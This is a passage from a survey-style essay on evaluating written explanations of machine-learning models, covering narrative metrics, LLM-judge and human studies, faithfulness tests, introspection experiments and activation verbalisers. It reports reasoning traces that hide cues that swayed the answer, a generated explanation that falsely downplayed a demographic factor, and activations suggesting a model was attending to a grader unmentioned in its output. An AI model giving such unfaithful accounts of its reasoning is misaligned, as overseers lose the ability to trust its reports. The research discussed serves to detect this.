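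Cedro and Martens argue that a list leaves readers to assemble the story, and that stories make it easier to reason and remember. They draw on research showing that readers slow down when a text jumps from one thing to another without a connecting word. They also draw on the philosophical view that a story explains an event only if it includes the event's causes. They derive four requirements from this: a continuous structure, explicit causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary.

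They also propose seven automatic measures of how narrative a text is. Most rely on perplexity (PPL), which is low when a language model can easily predict the words of a text. The Continuous Structure Rate, for instance, is the proportional rise in perplexity when a program shuffles the sentences:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

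Shuffling raised the perplexity of the loan narrative from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of 0.52. It raised the perplexity of the description from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of only 0.40, since the order of a list matters less. The Fluency-Diversity Rate is the square of the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, divided by the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The narrative scored 0.31 and the description 0.25. The other five measures combine how quickly a text becomes predictable with its share of distinct word pairs, distinct words, verbs, connecting words or causal phrases.

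Across six datasets, the measures generally separated template-based lists from prose by language models, but it is less clear that they detect explanation. To show that older measures are easy to fool, Cedro and Martens wrote a paragraph of nonsense that matched or beat the real narrative on most of them. It included the sentence "Therefore, the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction." But by their reported figures, the nonsense also has the same Fluency-Diversity Rate as the narrative, 0.31. It also contains several causal phrases, while the narrative has only one ("as a result"). None of the seven measures uses the feature scores, so a narrative that reversed the direction of every feature could score as well as an accurate one. Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they have not tested the measures against large-scale human assessment.

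A more serious objection is that a narrative makes causal claims the scores don't support. In the loan narrative, the model starts "by looking at" the credit amount, and the other features then change its assessment. Shapley values average over every possible order of the features, so this sequence comes only from the narrative.

Cedro and Martens compared several systems' explanations of the same prediction, all based on the same five scores. A negative score meant a lower risk, so the applicant's age, renting and sex, which all had negative scores, had counted in her favour.

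| System | Age (−0.12) | Renting (−0.04) | Being a woman (−0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explingo, without example texts | Raised the risk | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
| Explingo, with rules for narratives | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk | Lowered the risk |
| XAIstories, a system designed for narratives | A possible concern, outweighed by other factors | A possible concern, but less important | No significant influence |

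The XAIstories output also included the claim that the model had "focused more on financial and situational details than on personal demographics", but age, a demographic detail, had the second-largest score, almost equal to the credit amount's. This claim would have falsely reassured anyone checking the model for discrimination. Another suggestion in the output was that a large credit request "may signal confidence in repayment ability", although the request had counted against the applicant.

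The scores support some connecting words. A writer can truthfully say that the other factors outweighed the credit amount, because their scores add up to −0.22 against +0.13. But the scores don't show why youth or renting should count at all. A language model that has to explain this will draw on its general knowledge of lending, and may describe how lenders think rather than how the credit model works.

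### Good ratings without any scores

If the scores supply the content of an explanation, removing them should make it much worse. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *From XAI to Stories* (January 2026), which preceded their study of usefulness and used the same electricity data. They generated 660 explanations of forecasts for three different weeks, varying the forecasting model, the language model, the prompt, and whether the language model received SHAP scores, LIME scores or none. Two LLM judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, helpfulness, and relevance to lay readers and to experts.

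Explanations averaged 4.28 when written with SHAP or LIME scores and 4.24 when written without them. Supplying scores made a significant difference only to relevance for experts, where it accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The choice of language model accounted for 50 per cent of the variation on that measure and 20 to 38 per cent on the others. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 3.90.

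DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, so its lead may be inflated. This bias wouldn't explain why the feature scores made so little difference. Without them, the writer still received the forecast, the features and the forecasting model's usual errors, but no information about how the model had used the features. It could still write sensibly about winter heating and recent consumption. The judges' accuracy rating measured whether a text correctly reported the information its writer had received, so a writer with no scores couldn't lose marks for misreporting them. Lukassen and colleagues warn that they measured the quality of the explanations, not whether anyone makes better decisions with them.

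### Five tests of usefulness

To answer that question, their May study had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explain the forecasts for 60 weeks, using SHAP scores and a prompt that had earned high ratings. The same two models then acted as readers with limited technical knowledge and did tasks with or without the explanations. No humans took part. Across five experiments, the models made 2,730 judgments and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. In every comparison below, they had the features and SHAP scores even when they did not have the explanations.

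| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Confidence without and with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81, 3.92 |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81, 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast would change if three features changed | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97, 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57, 3.57 |
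| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98, 3.99 |
| Recognise a forecast from distorted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82, 3.89 |

Lukassen and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from the explanations on any task, but this does not show that the explanations made no difference. In the experiment with five earlier weeks, which gave explanations for those weeks but not for the one being judged, the results are consistent with anything from a modest loss to a large gain. The tasks were also hard to do from the information available. The error-size task had four possible answers, and 29 of the 60 weeks were "medium" (errors of 5 to 15 per cent). Answering "medium" every time would have been right 48 per cent of the time, which is better than the judges did with or without explanations. Given the same features, scores, error figures and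 explanations, the judges were right 39.2 per cent of the time in one experiment and 47.9 per cent in the other, a larger gap than any between conditions within either experiment.

The placebo experiment tested why confidence rises. Some judgments came with the explanation for the right week, some with an explanation written for a different week, and some with none. The mismatched text is a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no information about the decision. With it, accuracy was 45.8 per cent and confidence was 3.90, both close to the figures for the genuine text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content.

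The evidence for this is only suggestive. The genuine text raised confidence significantly compared with no text, but the effect of the mismatched text narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051), and the increases were only 0.14 and 0.09 of a point. In the first experiment, most of the rise in confidence came from showing the scores and error figures together, before any explanation appeared. The mismatched text was also an imperfect placebo. It was borrowed from another week, but the model's general error figures are the same every week, so it could still report them correctly.

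The clearest result came from the distorted data. The researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with abnormally low figures for weeks in the colder part of the year and abnormally high figures for weeks in the warmer part. They then reran the forecasting model and SHAP, and had the language models write new explanations. These accurately described the new scores, but the scores came from inputs unlike anything in the forecasting model's training data. The judges recognised 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15 per cent with one. The explanations also made the judges slightly more likely to call normal forecasts reliable, so the main effect was probably to reassure them.

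Prose explanations can avoid this result. The prompt made a favourable verdict likely because it asked the writers to tell the reader how much confidence to place in the forecast and gave them error figures from normal weeks. Language models can also express doubt without being told to. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, GPT-3.5 questioned 55 per cent of the classifier's wrong verdicts on film reviews and none of its correct ones. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation, so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

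They expect people to be even more susceptible than the LLM judges, but have no data on this. Any evaluation of explanations that uses LLM judges raises the question of how well they can stand in for people.

### What people report

People respond favourably to text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven visual explanations, including a SHAP chart, a LIME chart and a heat map of a circuit board. Each participant saw all seven both with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of two orders. After each explanation, they rated how far they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

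On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose significantly for all seven visualisations. The gains were larger among people who rarely used explanation tools. Only 75 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations by GPT-4o, also gave similar results.

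The text added information that wasn't in the pictures. The prompt required a guide to reading the chart, an example or analogy, and any evidence that the method improved accuracy. The circuit-board text cited an earlier study in which heat maps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which is a good reason to trust a heat map. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a helpful caption, but can't separate the effect of prose from that of the extra information.

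Truss and colleagues also found that participants whose perceived understanding rose tended to report more trust. Almost all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Both measures were self-reported, so the researchers can't tell whether the text helped participants understand the model or only made them think they did. The researchers did not test comprehension or observe whether anyone relied on the predictions.

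*Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 56 participants, has similar limits. It used fitness-tracker data to classify people's well-being as positive or negative, then compared a LIME chart of the reasons for one person's classification with a paragraph by Llama 3, a small language model. When each participant saw only one of the two, the ratings did not differ significantly. When participants saw both side by side, they clearly preferred the paragraph. On a scale from −3 to 3, its average rating for practical qualities such as clarity and ease of use was 1.00, compared with −0.16 for the chart.

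However, Llama 3 estimated the importance of each feature itself after being given examples of LIME explanations, so its paragraph could differ from the chart in content as well as form. It also wrote that the user's lack of physical activity "may be contributing to their negative well-being". That is a claim about the person's life, whereas LIME can only indicate which measurements led the classifier to put them in that group.

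### Why understanding and accuracy can disagree

The human ratings and the LLM judges' results can both be accurate. Ratings of perceived understanding measure how well people think they understand. Someone who learns that yellow marks the influential parts of a heat map may sincerely report understanding the model better, but may still be unable to tell when its next prediction will be wrong, because that may depend on facts that neither the map nor the text contains.

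The design of the May study makes this especially clear. Let *I* be all the information that the writer of an explanation had, including the features, the scores and the model's usual errors, and let *Y* be the correct answer to the task. If the writer knew nothing else about *Y*, then

$$P(Y \mid I, S_V) = P(Y \mid I)$$

The text can improve the odds of a correct answer only for a reader who would otherwise miss or misunderstand something in *I*. The LLM judges had all this information and were the same two models that had written the explanations, so they could presumably read the scores as well as the writers could. Many of Truss and colleagues' participants had more trouble. Without the text, they rated their own understanding of the most complicated SHAP chart at only 3.11 on average. An explanation might well have improved their accuracy on a suitable task, but the study didn't include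 such a task.

*Saliency Map Verbalization* tested explanations on only ten people, all with a background in computational linguistics. They saw a text with an explanation and guessed how the classifier had labelled it, then rated the explanation from 1 to 7. For film reviews, GPT-3.5's explanations received higher ratings than heat maps and led to more correct guesses (94.1 per cent against 90.8). For news articles, participants again found the prose easier to understand (5.77 against 5.02) and more helpful (5.63 against 5.26), but their guesses were slightly less accurate (77.6 per cent against 79.8). One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 tended to leave out high-scoring words that make little intuitive sense, such as function words. This makes an explanation easier to read but removes some of the evidence about how the classifier behaves.

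## Faithfulness: does the text report what drove the answer?

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what determined the model's output, even if that output was wrong. An explanation that attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debt but leaves out a postcode that mattered just as much is only partly faithful.

Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, and people can't supply one. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. Measuring how well people work with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions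 because the sensible-looking heat maps would accompany the right answers, but the heat maps would still misreport what the model had used. Researchers usually change something instead and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Deleting the evidence

For a feature attribution, the simplest change is to delete the parts of the input with the highest scores. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages supporting each label, is associated with two measures of this kind. If *x* is the input, *h* the highlighted part and *ŷ* the model's original output, they are

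$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus h), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid h)$$

where *x* ∖ *h* is the input without the highlighted part. High comprehensiveness means that the original output becomes much less likely once the highlighted part has gone. A sufficiency value near or below zero means that the highlighted part is enough to support the output by itself.

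In the loan example, the approval score was 0.45 with both features known, 0.70 with only income known, and 0.40 with only debt known. If the scores are probabilities of approval, the probability of refusal with both features known is 0.55.

| Highlighted feature | Refusal without it | Comprehensiveness | Refusal with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
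| Income | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The debt passes both tests as an explanation of the refusal, and income fails both.

Deletion works less well on prose. A sentence without its main words may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Developers can also exploit the difference between whole and damaged texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that detects when words are missing and changes the model's behaviour only then. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, compared with 0.16 for LIME without the method. The model's performance on complete texts did not change.

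A written explanation poses a different problem because, as Sun notes, it can't be deleted from the input. "The debt is too large" doesn't appear on the application. A tester can delete the debt, but that checks only whether the debt mattered. The result could be the same if the model had refused because the debt was suspiciously small. If the explanation is a post-hoc rationale, deleting it can't affect the answer, because the model has already given it.

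One compromise is to ask the model for a list of words instead of a sentence. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, prompted language models to pick out the input words that mattered most to a classification. They then masked those words and counted how often the classification changed, and did the same with words chosen by three attribution methods. After they fine-tuned three small open models (trained them further on examples of each task), masking the words chosen by at least one attribution method changed more classifications than masking the model's own list, for every model on all three datasets. With Mistral-7B and the sentence pairs from e-SNLI, masking the words chosen by a gradient method changed 50 per cent of the labels, compared with 16 per cent for the words the model had listed.

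Masking random words changed 27 per cent of labels, more than masking the words the model itself had listed. This is partly because models sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. The test didn't work before fine-tuning, because the models favoured particular labels so heavily that the input hardly mattered. Masking every word of both sentences changed none of Mistral-7B's labels.

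Fayyaz and colleagues also compared the chosen words with those that people had marked. After fine-tuning, an attribution method agreed best with people in seven of the nine model-dataset combinations. Brandl and Eberle (2024) found almost the opposite in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. On English film reviews, the words that three of their four models listed agreed moderately with people's choices (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Words chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, showed little or no agreement. The two kinds of explanation were about equally faithful.

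The studies used different attribution methods, and Brandl and Eberle's tended to give its highest scores to the prompt's instructions rather than the text being classified. Brandl and Eberle also requested explanations only for correct answers, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included wrong ones. Neither study supports a general rule that a model's own explanation is less faithful than an attribution.

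### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues for a much stronger conclusion without relying on any particular test. The argument has three premises:

1. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model simply runs again, producing more text one word at a time, just as it produced the answer.
2. A true explanation of how the answer arose would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers the network computed along the way).
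3. The model has no access to those facts when it writes the explanation.

Sarkar concludes that the text can't reflect how the answer arose, and calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may affect the answer, but the model still has no information about its own computation to put in the explanation. As a warning, Sarkar cites the New York lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. To check them, the lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one was real, and it had replied that the case was real and that legal databases contained it.

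An explanation is just more generated text, but the computation behind the answer could still influence that text.

The demand for facts about parameters or activations is more questionable. People rarely explain their behaviour by describing their neurons, and Sarkar acknowledges that their explanations still work well enough in everyday life. A tester can check "I refused because of the debt" by changing the debt, even though the explanation doesn't mention a mechanism. So an explanation can be faithful at the level of reasons without describing the mechanism. The comparison with people doesn't show that models' explanations *are* faithful, though, because people misreport their reasons too, as in the research on admissions decisions that Tan cites. Sarkar uses the comparison to argue that a self-explanation can help users weigh the arguments for and against an answer, provided that the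 interface warns them that it isn't an account of how the model got there.

The remaining claim, that the model has no access to its own computation, is an empirical one. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps intermediate results for the words it has already processed and uses them to produce later ones. An explanation written in the same conversation can therefore depend on what the network computed while producing the answer, as well as on the answer's wording. Experiments on introspection test whether models use these intermediate results when explaining their answers.

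### Experiments on introspection

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Looking Inward* that a model with inside information should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model was trained to predict that behaviour. They fine-tuned each model on questions about how it would behave in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the first. Both had to answer without a reasoning trace, and the test questions came from datasets that neither had trained on.

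| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Although GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, it predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent even with more examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no predictions, but GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

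*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training data or in how two models generalise could alone make each model better at predicting itself. Testing the pair in both directions shows that neither is simply the better predictor, but doesn't rule out this explanation. The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't rule it out either, because the extra training altered both the behaviour and the network that predicts it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from outside inference. It does report privileged access in frontier models, but finds that the ability doesn't readily transfer between models or tasks.

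The most important result for explanations in *Looking Inward* is that Llama had no advantage over another model in predicting what would sway its own answers. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict the effect of hints and follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure?", which are influences a faithful explanation has to report. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5 per cent. Models also did no better than simple guessing when predicting their longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

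In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a Claude model could detect a concept added to its activations. Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a numerical pattern for the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to say yes before mentioning the concept and then identify it, so that it couldn't work out the answer by reading its own text.

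Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected thought in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Injection didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards agreement. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

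Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on Sarkar's premise. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from *before* the response, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had written therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the visible text. (The account was also wrong, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.)

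So a model can sometimes draw on its own computation, but this is little reason to trust ordinary self-explanations. Opus 4.1 failed four times out of five even when the prompt had told it what to look for. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had detected the injection. Naming a planted concept is also much simpler than explaining why a loan application failed. Lindsey warns that other details in the successful reports, such as how the thought "felt", may be invented. The most capable models in the study did best, and more recent ones may do better still, but readers can't tell from a self-explanation alone whether it is grounded in the model's computation, so it has to be tested.

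### Tests for written explanations

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cue that the model ought to ignore. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. A different answer meant that the square had influenced the model. An explanation of the wrong answer that discussed only the subject of the question might be intelligent and even factually correct, but it would leave out the square's influence on the answer.

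Sun dates the use of this test on reasoning traces to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, which used cues such as the position of the answer or the user's own opinion. A trace could give a coherent argument for the answer a cue favoured without acknowledging the cue. Bazzani and Mossing cite this work and a 2025 follow-up as grounds for not always relying on a model's written reasoning. Sun also reports a 2026 objection that a trace may omit a cue because the model had too little room to write everything down. That would make the trace incomplete but not necessarily deceptive, although a reader who needed to know about the square still wouldn't learn about it from the trace.

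Other tests edit an ordinary detail of the input instead of planting an artificial cue. Suppose a loan application describes its author as a nurse, and the model approves it. A tester inserts the word "freelance", and the model now refuses, explaining that the debt is too large. The debt hasn't changed, so the explanation leaves out what changed the decision. Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2023. Some later versions count a shift in the probability of an answer even if the answer itself stays the same. Others, such as the one by Matton and colleagues in 2025, change a whole concept instead of a single word, for example by turning the nurse into a teacher wherever the job comes up.

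These tests are better at detecting bad explanations than at confirming good ones. An explanation that repeated the entire application would always pass a simple check for the inserted word. So would one that cited "freelance" as a point in the applicant's favour when the word had counted against them. The tests can also only detect influences that someone has thought of changing.

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that such tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, because they don't examine whether the same computation lies behind the answer and the explanation. Their alternative compares which parts of the input influenced each one. Imagine that an attribution method gives these results for a refused loan:

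| Part of the application | Share of influence on the answer | Share of influence on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10% | 30% |
| Debt | 20% | 65% |
| Postcode | 70% | 5% |

The postcode dominated the decision but had almost no influence on the writing of the explanation. The cosine similarity between the two lists of shares is only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical proportions. This mismatch is a good reason to doubt the explanation. But a match wouldn't prove much, because the shares measure what influenced the explanation, not whether its claims are true. For example, the sentence "I paid no attention to the postcode" could depend heavily on the postcode and still be false.

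Reasoning traces allow a more direct test because they come before the answer. A tester can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have reached the answer another way. Another method, unlearning, tries to remove the knowledge in a particular step from the model's parameters, not only from the text. However, Sun reports that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially.

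To check whether faithfulness tests agree, Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one test of reasoning traces and then measured them on others. Improvements on one test that edited the text didn't consistently carry over to other tests of the same type. A developer who reports that a model has become "more faithful" may therefore have improved little beyond its performance on one test.

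### What the tests take for granted

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness but do not endorse them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that all three fail for language models that explain themselves.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. On this view, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. The assumption is doubtful even for people, since two loan officers can reject the same applicants for different reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the same language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. If a model refuses an application in 60 per cent of runs, two runs on the unchanged form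 will disagree 48 per cent of the time. A tester who compares one run before editing the form with one run after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the edit. Running each version many times solves the problem but takes more computation.

According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But inputs that look the same to a person can affect a language model very differently. Removing a comma or adding "Please answer this question" can change the output. If a model approves a loan for a nurse but refuses it when the applicant is changed to a teacher, the new job may be responsible, or the model may have reacted to a trivial difference in wording. Testers can estimate how often this happens by making edits that shouldn't matter. A harder problem is that asking for an explanation can affect the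 decision, so the explained answer may not be the one the model would otherwise have given.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The loan model violates it, because income adds less when the debt is known. Herrewijnen and colleagues are more concerned about background knowledge, because language models sometimes still predict a sentiment after a tester has removed every word that expresses one. They concede that this could count against an explanation that credited those words. It could also mean that the model had more than one sufficient reason and used another when the first was removed. The experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues may be an example. On short medical biographies, masking the words chosen by a gradient method changed 30 per cent of Mistral-7B's labels before fine-tuning and 16 per cent after.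 They suggest that the model had learned to use more of the remaining words, but the masked words might still have driven the original answer.

These objections weaken any verdict based on a single edit, but most of them call for better controls rather than abandoning the tests. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend graded judgements instead of searching for counterexamples. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so someone will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know that a method is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues would focus instead on whether explanations help people act well. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs the kind of test they criticise.

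### Text generated from internal activity

If the trouble with self-explanations is that they may have no connection with the model's computation, one remedy is to generate text from the computation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It uses two language models. A "verbaliser" receives an activation *a* from the model under study and writes a short text *z* about it. A "reconstructor" receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train the two together to reduce the average error

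$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert a - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2\bigr], \qquad z \sim \text{verbaliser}(a)$$

A text that captures more of the information in the activation should allow a better reconstruction. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This meets Sarkar's demand that an explanation draw on the model's activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't require the text to be readable or even meaningfully related to the activation. They keep the text readable by first training the verbaliser on ordinary summaries, and then check its output by other means.

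In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation generated at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, made matching changes elsewhere in it, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activations. With a strong enough change, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because editing the explanation changed Claude's output.

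The method can also reveal what a model's own text leaves out. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found activations that seemed to concern a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In an earlier case, a version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The generated texts suggested that the model assumed the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English prompts with foreign-language replies.

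But the texts also contain false statements. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for several neighbouring words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of verifiably false claims in the original work didn't fall with more training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour during training but also gained unsupported details, and proposes a different training method that limits the growth of these details.

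In November 2026, Bazzani and Anthropic's Mossing still wrote that the texts often contained significant hallucinations that made them hard to rely on. They reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final phase of training. Applying the reward throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges.

Their test with the black squares directly checks whether the method's text reports what drove the answer. An LLM judge read the text generated from Qwen3-8B's activation at the misleading square and decided whether the square had influenced the answer. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the square. They also cite a 2026 study in which several techniques for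 reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. For now, the surest way to check whether the square mattered is to remove it and ask the question again.

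## Simulatability: does the explanation help predict the model?

A loan applicant who is told they were refused because their debt was too large will expect to do better after paying it off. If the lender's model then refuses the same application with no debt, the explanation has misled the applicant, even if it sounded sensible. Researchers measure simulatability by asking people, or language models in their place, to predict the model's output on other inputs and counting the correct predictions.

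In *forward simulation*, the predictor sees an input and predicts the model's output for it. The predictor may see the explanation alongside that input, or may study earlier inputs with their explanations. In *counterfactual simulation*, the predictor sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input, such as the application without the debt. Lukassen and colleagues gave their LLM judges a task of this kind with electricity forecasts. In both, the researcher compares predictions made with and without the explanation.

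Simulatability is well suited to comparing highlights with sentences, because a predictor can read either kind of explanation and then answer the same question about the same input. Deletion tests work only for highlights. For this reason, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, propose simulatability as a common basis for comparison.

A completely faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate prediction, as Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out in *ALMANACS*, but a good score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. If the lender's model rejects applicants by postcode, and applicants with large debts mostly live in the rejected postcodes, "the debt was too large" will correctly predict many refusals but give the wrong reason for them.

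### Early tests with highlights

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict the outputs of text and tabular classifiers before and after seeing explanations. They tested five methods, including LIME and anchors, and the explanations clearly helped in only a few cases, such as LIME on tabular data. Mills and colleagues describe the results for feature attribution as mixed to weak.

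Results for images were similar. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether an image classifier would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones: six in which the classifier had found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants saw these examples with saliency maps. Participants earned an extra 50p for each correct prediction.

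Participants who saw saliency maps correctly predicted the classifier's output 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (*p* = 0.045). The maps helped people notice features that the classifier reacted to, but Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that they helped very little in predicting its output for a new image. Someone who learns that rails make the classifier more likely to answer "train" still doesn't know how much they matter, or what else in the next image might outweigh them.

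### When the text gives the answer away

Explanations written in sentences complicate forward simulation because they can reveal the answer. Suppose the predictor has to guess the lender's decision and reads "The debt is too large, so a loan would be unsafe." The guess will be right, but only because the text has revealed the decision. "I declined" would work just as well. Researchers call this answer leakage, or label leakage. A saliency map can leak the answer too, but a sentence that argues for a conclusion almost always does.

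Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They first check whether a predictor can work out the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{adjusted gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\bigr)$$

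In a set of 100 explanations, 80 might leak the model's answer and raise accuracy at predicting it from 70 to 95 per cent, while the other 20 lower accuracy from 70 to 65 per cent. The plain average gain would be 19 points, all of it from the leaking explanations. The adjusted gain gives the two groups equal weight, so it would be (25 − 5) / 2, or 10 points. This correction stops leaking explanations from dominating the result just because they are common, although their gains still count.

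Counterfactual simulation avoids much of the problem. The predictor already knows the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that repeats it gives no advantage. Mills and colleagues instead never show the predictor an explanation of the test question. In both designs, though, an explanation can still help by giving facts about the subject rather than about the model.

### Measuring the gain

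Let Acc be the share of correct predictions. The usual measure is the simulatability gain, which Hase and colleagues used in 2020:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

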